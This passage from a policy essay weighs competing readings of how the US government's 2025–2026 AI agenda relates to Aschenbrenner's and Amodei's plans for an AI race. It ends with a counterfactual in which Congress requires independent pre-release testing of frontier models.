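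Ball also describes a legal route to something like The Project. Under the Defense Production Act, a president could declare advanced computing hardware scarce and essential to national security, and give the government priority access to it. If the government's needs were large enough, nobody else would get much. He doubts this will happen, partly because the government would have to pay the market price and partly because it needs a healthy AI industry.

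The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise, that these measures lead toward government direction. The export controls and the testing program affect who can use a finished model and when, but they give officials no say over which model a company trains next. Looking back on the Action Plan, Ball describes AI development as something "the government's not leading". He also regards the export controls as a departure from the plan, which was meant to persuade foreigners that America would not switch off their AI. The events that look most like The Project therefore partly reversed the dominance agenda.

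Another problem with calling a policy an early form of state control is that almost any growth in government involvement would fit that description, just as it would fit Aschenbrenner's forecast. For example, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Trump describing his idea of making the public partners in AI companies as "a partnership in this revolution". This could be a first step toward state control, but it could equally be a way to share profits.

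It hardly works for Amodei at all, since he never asked for government direction.

### The race without the restraint

A more critical reading accuses the administration of taking half of each plan:

1. Aschenbrenner and Amodei defended a race for AI only on certain conditions.
2. The agenda kept the race.
3. It dropped the conditions.
4. Keeping a plan's means without its conditions distorts the plan.
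5. The agenda therefore distorted both plans.

Critics have argued for parts of this reading, though no prominent critic has made the whole case about these two essays. In September 2026, after the leaders of the major AI companies called for slower development and federal legislation, Trump replied, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this terrible policy. Trump's reply is an unusually clear example of a politician using the race as a reason to reject restraint.

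The claim about dropped conditions is mostly right, but the Action Plan did fund safety research and keep a federal testing body. Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* observed that both AI safety groups and the investor Marc Andreessen could support the plan. Ball admits that it said little about governing AI. He says this was partly because the subject was politically difficult inside the administration, and partly because he thought it mostly needed new laws, while the plan covered only what the executive branch could do alone. Those reasons are a fair excuse for the plan but a poor one for the agenda as a whole, since the administration later proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a federal regulator.

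Officials also hastily returned to restraint in 2026, when they blocked foreigners' access to a model because of security fears. This came closer to a safety condition than anything in the Action Plan. But the government's explanation kept changing, according to the notes to Ball's interview, and there was no written condition for a developer to meet.

The weaker premise is that the agenda kept Aschenbrenner's race with China. He wanted a lead of about two years, which meant keeping chips and secrets from China. ChinaTalk's *Trump's AI Action Plan* complains that the administration had shown how much it feared Chinese controls on rare earths, and that it was willing to make concessions on chip controls that earlier presidents had refused to bargain over. A government that sells advanced chips to its rival is still competing, perhaps for market share, but not for the lead Aschenbrenner wanted.

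"Restraint" is also the wrong word for what the agenda left out of Amodei's 2024 plan, which was the offer to share AI's benefits.

### Industrial policy in borrowed language

The resemblance might also be mostly verbal:

1. Governments often help an industry grow by easing permits, funding research, buying its products and promoting exports.
2. The agenda's main measures were of this kind.
3. Officials had good reasons for those measures even if they did not expect superintelligence.
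4. Phrases like "AI race" and "Manhattan Project" were common before either essay.
5. The agenda was therefore industrial policy that shared the plans' vocabulary.

This reading has the most support, although its supporters emphasize different things. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said that the Action Plan reads like a "wish list" for Silicon Valley's big AI firms. The Wilson Center sees the plan as a bid for the largest AI ecosystem. Sacks would reject West's tone, but his doubts about take-off fit this reading well. An official who expects several companies to keep overtaking one another will care more about permits and exports than about guarding one decisive invention.

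The main difficulty for the claim that officials did not need to expect superintelligence is that Ball wrote the plan with very capable AI in mind. He wrote for officials as they were in 2025 and for the same people later, when they might be 30 or 50 percent more "AGI pilled", meaning convinced that general AI was coming. He hoped they would then reread the plan and see it differently, which he calls a strange exercise in interpretation. On this account, intelligence on foreign frontier projects and emergency access to data centers were preparations for AGI, described in bureaucratic language.

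His intentions matter less than they might seem to, because a hidden meaning in the Action Plan could not have guided the people in charge if they never found it. By his own account, cabinet secretaries do not consult the plan in a crisis. He says that when Claude Mythos alarmed them in 2026, they reinvented some of the plan's ideas from first principles, such as building technical expertise in government.

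"Industrial policy" describes the agenda of 2025 well, but it explains the government's behavior outside the plan in 2026 less well. Governments do not usually try to cut off one of their own leading companies, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, or withdraw a popular product from the market overnight. Sacks was also only partly right about the technology. No company has left the others far behind, as he predicted. But by September 2026, Hashim and colleagues report, Anthropic said that AI was leading more than a quarter of its research and development, which looks more like the start of self-improvement than Sacks expected.

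### A flaw in the plans

The last reading puts some of the blame on Aschenbrenner and Amodei:

1. Each plan combines an argument for racing with conditions on how to race.
2. Racing offers a government benefits now, while the conditions cost something later.
3. Nothing in either plan makes the race depend on accepting the conditions.
4. Governments can therefore be expected to adopt the argument for racing and leave the conditions.
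5. A plan that predictably gets adopted this way is a bad plan.

Nobody prominent has argued exactly this. Tegmark objects to racing even when the conditions are met, as do Katzke and Futerman. The AI Now Institute comes closest, arguing that the promise of imminent AGI is "tilting the scales" in many debates about AI. If so, an author who says superintelligence is close strengthens the case for speed, whatever he goes on to recommend.

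The Foundation for American Innovation's submission is a small but useful test because the government had asked for it. It proposed exempting data centers from environmental review, opening federal land to them, evaluating Chinese models, and restoring a version of Biden's disclosure rules for frontier developers. The Action Plan contained something like each of the first three proposals but left out the disclosure rules. Many others had asked for easier permits, so the submission may not have influenced the plan. Even so, officials received all four proposals and omitted the only one that would have burdened developers.

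The argument depends most on its final step. A proposal can be good advice even if a government adopts only part of it, as governments often do. But when governments are likely to skip a part, a good adviser looks for a plan that works without it. Aschenbrenner had reason to expect this problem, because he predicted that officials would panic and overreact, yet he relied on them to slow down at the right moment.

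A plan can tie the two halves together. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, wanted the government to lease federal land to data center companies in exchange for security guarantees. In the Statecraft interview, Ball says he disliked this because a later administration could write whatever it wanted into the lease. The idea survived in one place, the Energy Department's Idaho laboratory, where the department asked companies that wanted to build data centers to submit a security plan.

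This reading also depends less on the agenda than it appears to. If officials did not take the argument for racing from the essays, the agenda illustrates how such plans can fail but does not show that these two plans failed.

### The same measures with mandatory testing

Suppose the government had done everything it did from January 2025, including the chip sales and the Gulf data centers, but Congress had also required independent testing of every frontier model before release and let officials block any model that failed. Voters might have supported such a law. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity".

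If the agenda's only fault was the missing restraint, this law should have made it acceptable to both authors. Their published positions suggest otherwise:

| Author | What he asked for | Would the testing law provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Laboratories that can resist Chinese spies | No |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A government chain of command | No |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AGI data centers kept out of dictatorships | No |
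| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Time to slow down for safety | Partly, if the country has enough of a lead |
| Amodei, 2024 | A coalition that shares AI's benefits in return for support for democracy | No |
| Amodei, 2024 to 2026 | Strict limits on China's access to chips | No |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Power to block a dangerous release | Yes |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Power to block training and internal use | No |

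Aschenbrenner would probably still reject the package. He thought regulation was too slow for an intelligence explosion. Testing before release also does not help a company whose secrets have already leaked, since a thief would not have to submit anything for testing. In September 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues, security researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI and reached many of its algorithmic secrets.

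Amodei's answer would depend on the date. Anthropic's response to the Action Plan suggests that in July 2025 he would have accepted the package but objected to the chip sales. By June 2026 the law would have met his main demand on safety, but by November it would have fallen short. It would not have settled his dispute with the Pentagon either, because a model can pass every test for biological and cyber risks and still be very good at surveillance. In an interview on February 28, 2026 (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026), he said he wanted Congress to set formal guardrails for military AI.

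The kind of testing matters too. The easiest way to get a testing law in 2026 might have been to make the intelligence agencies' voluntary program compulsory. Ball worries that under that program a few officials with little knowledge of AI would make decisions in secret that the public could not check. Aschenbrenner might not mind the secrecy, since he wanted the most advanced work hidden. Amodei asked for a qualified third party and a defined process, so a compulsory version of the secret program would let the government block models, as he wanted, but without the protections he wanted.

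The test counts most against the reading that the agenda was the two plans minus restraint. Adding restraint would not turn the agenda into either plan, because it would still lack Aschenbrenner's command and security and Amodei's coalition. The test also counts against the early-form reading, because a testing law would leave the companies in charge of training. The industrial-policy reading is compatible with such a law, since governments promote aircraft and drug makers while requiring their products to pass tests. The law would also fix part of the flaw in the plans, because a company could no longer release a model without meeting the condition.
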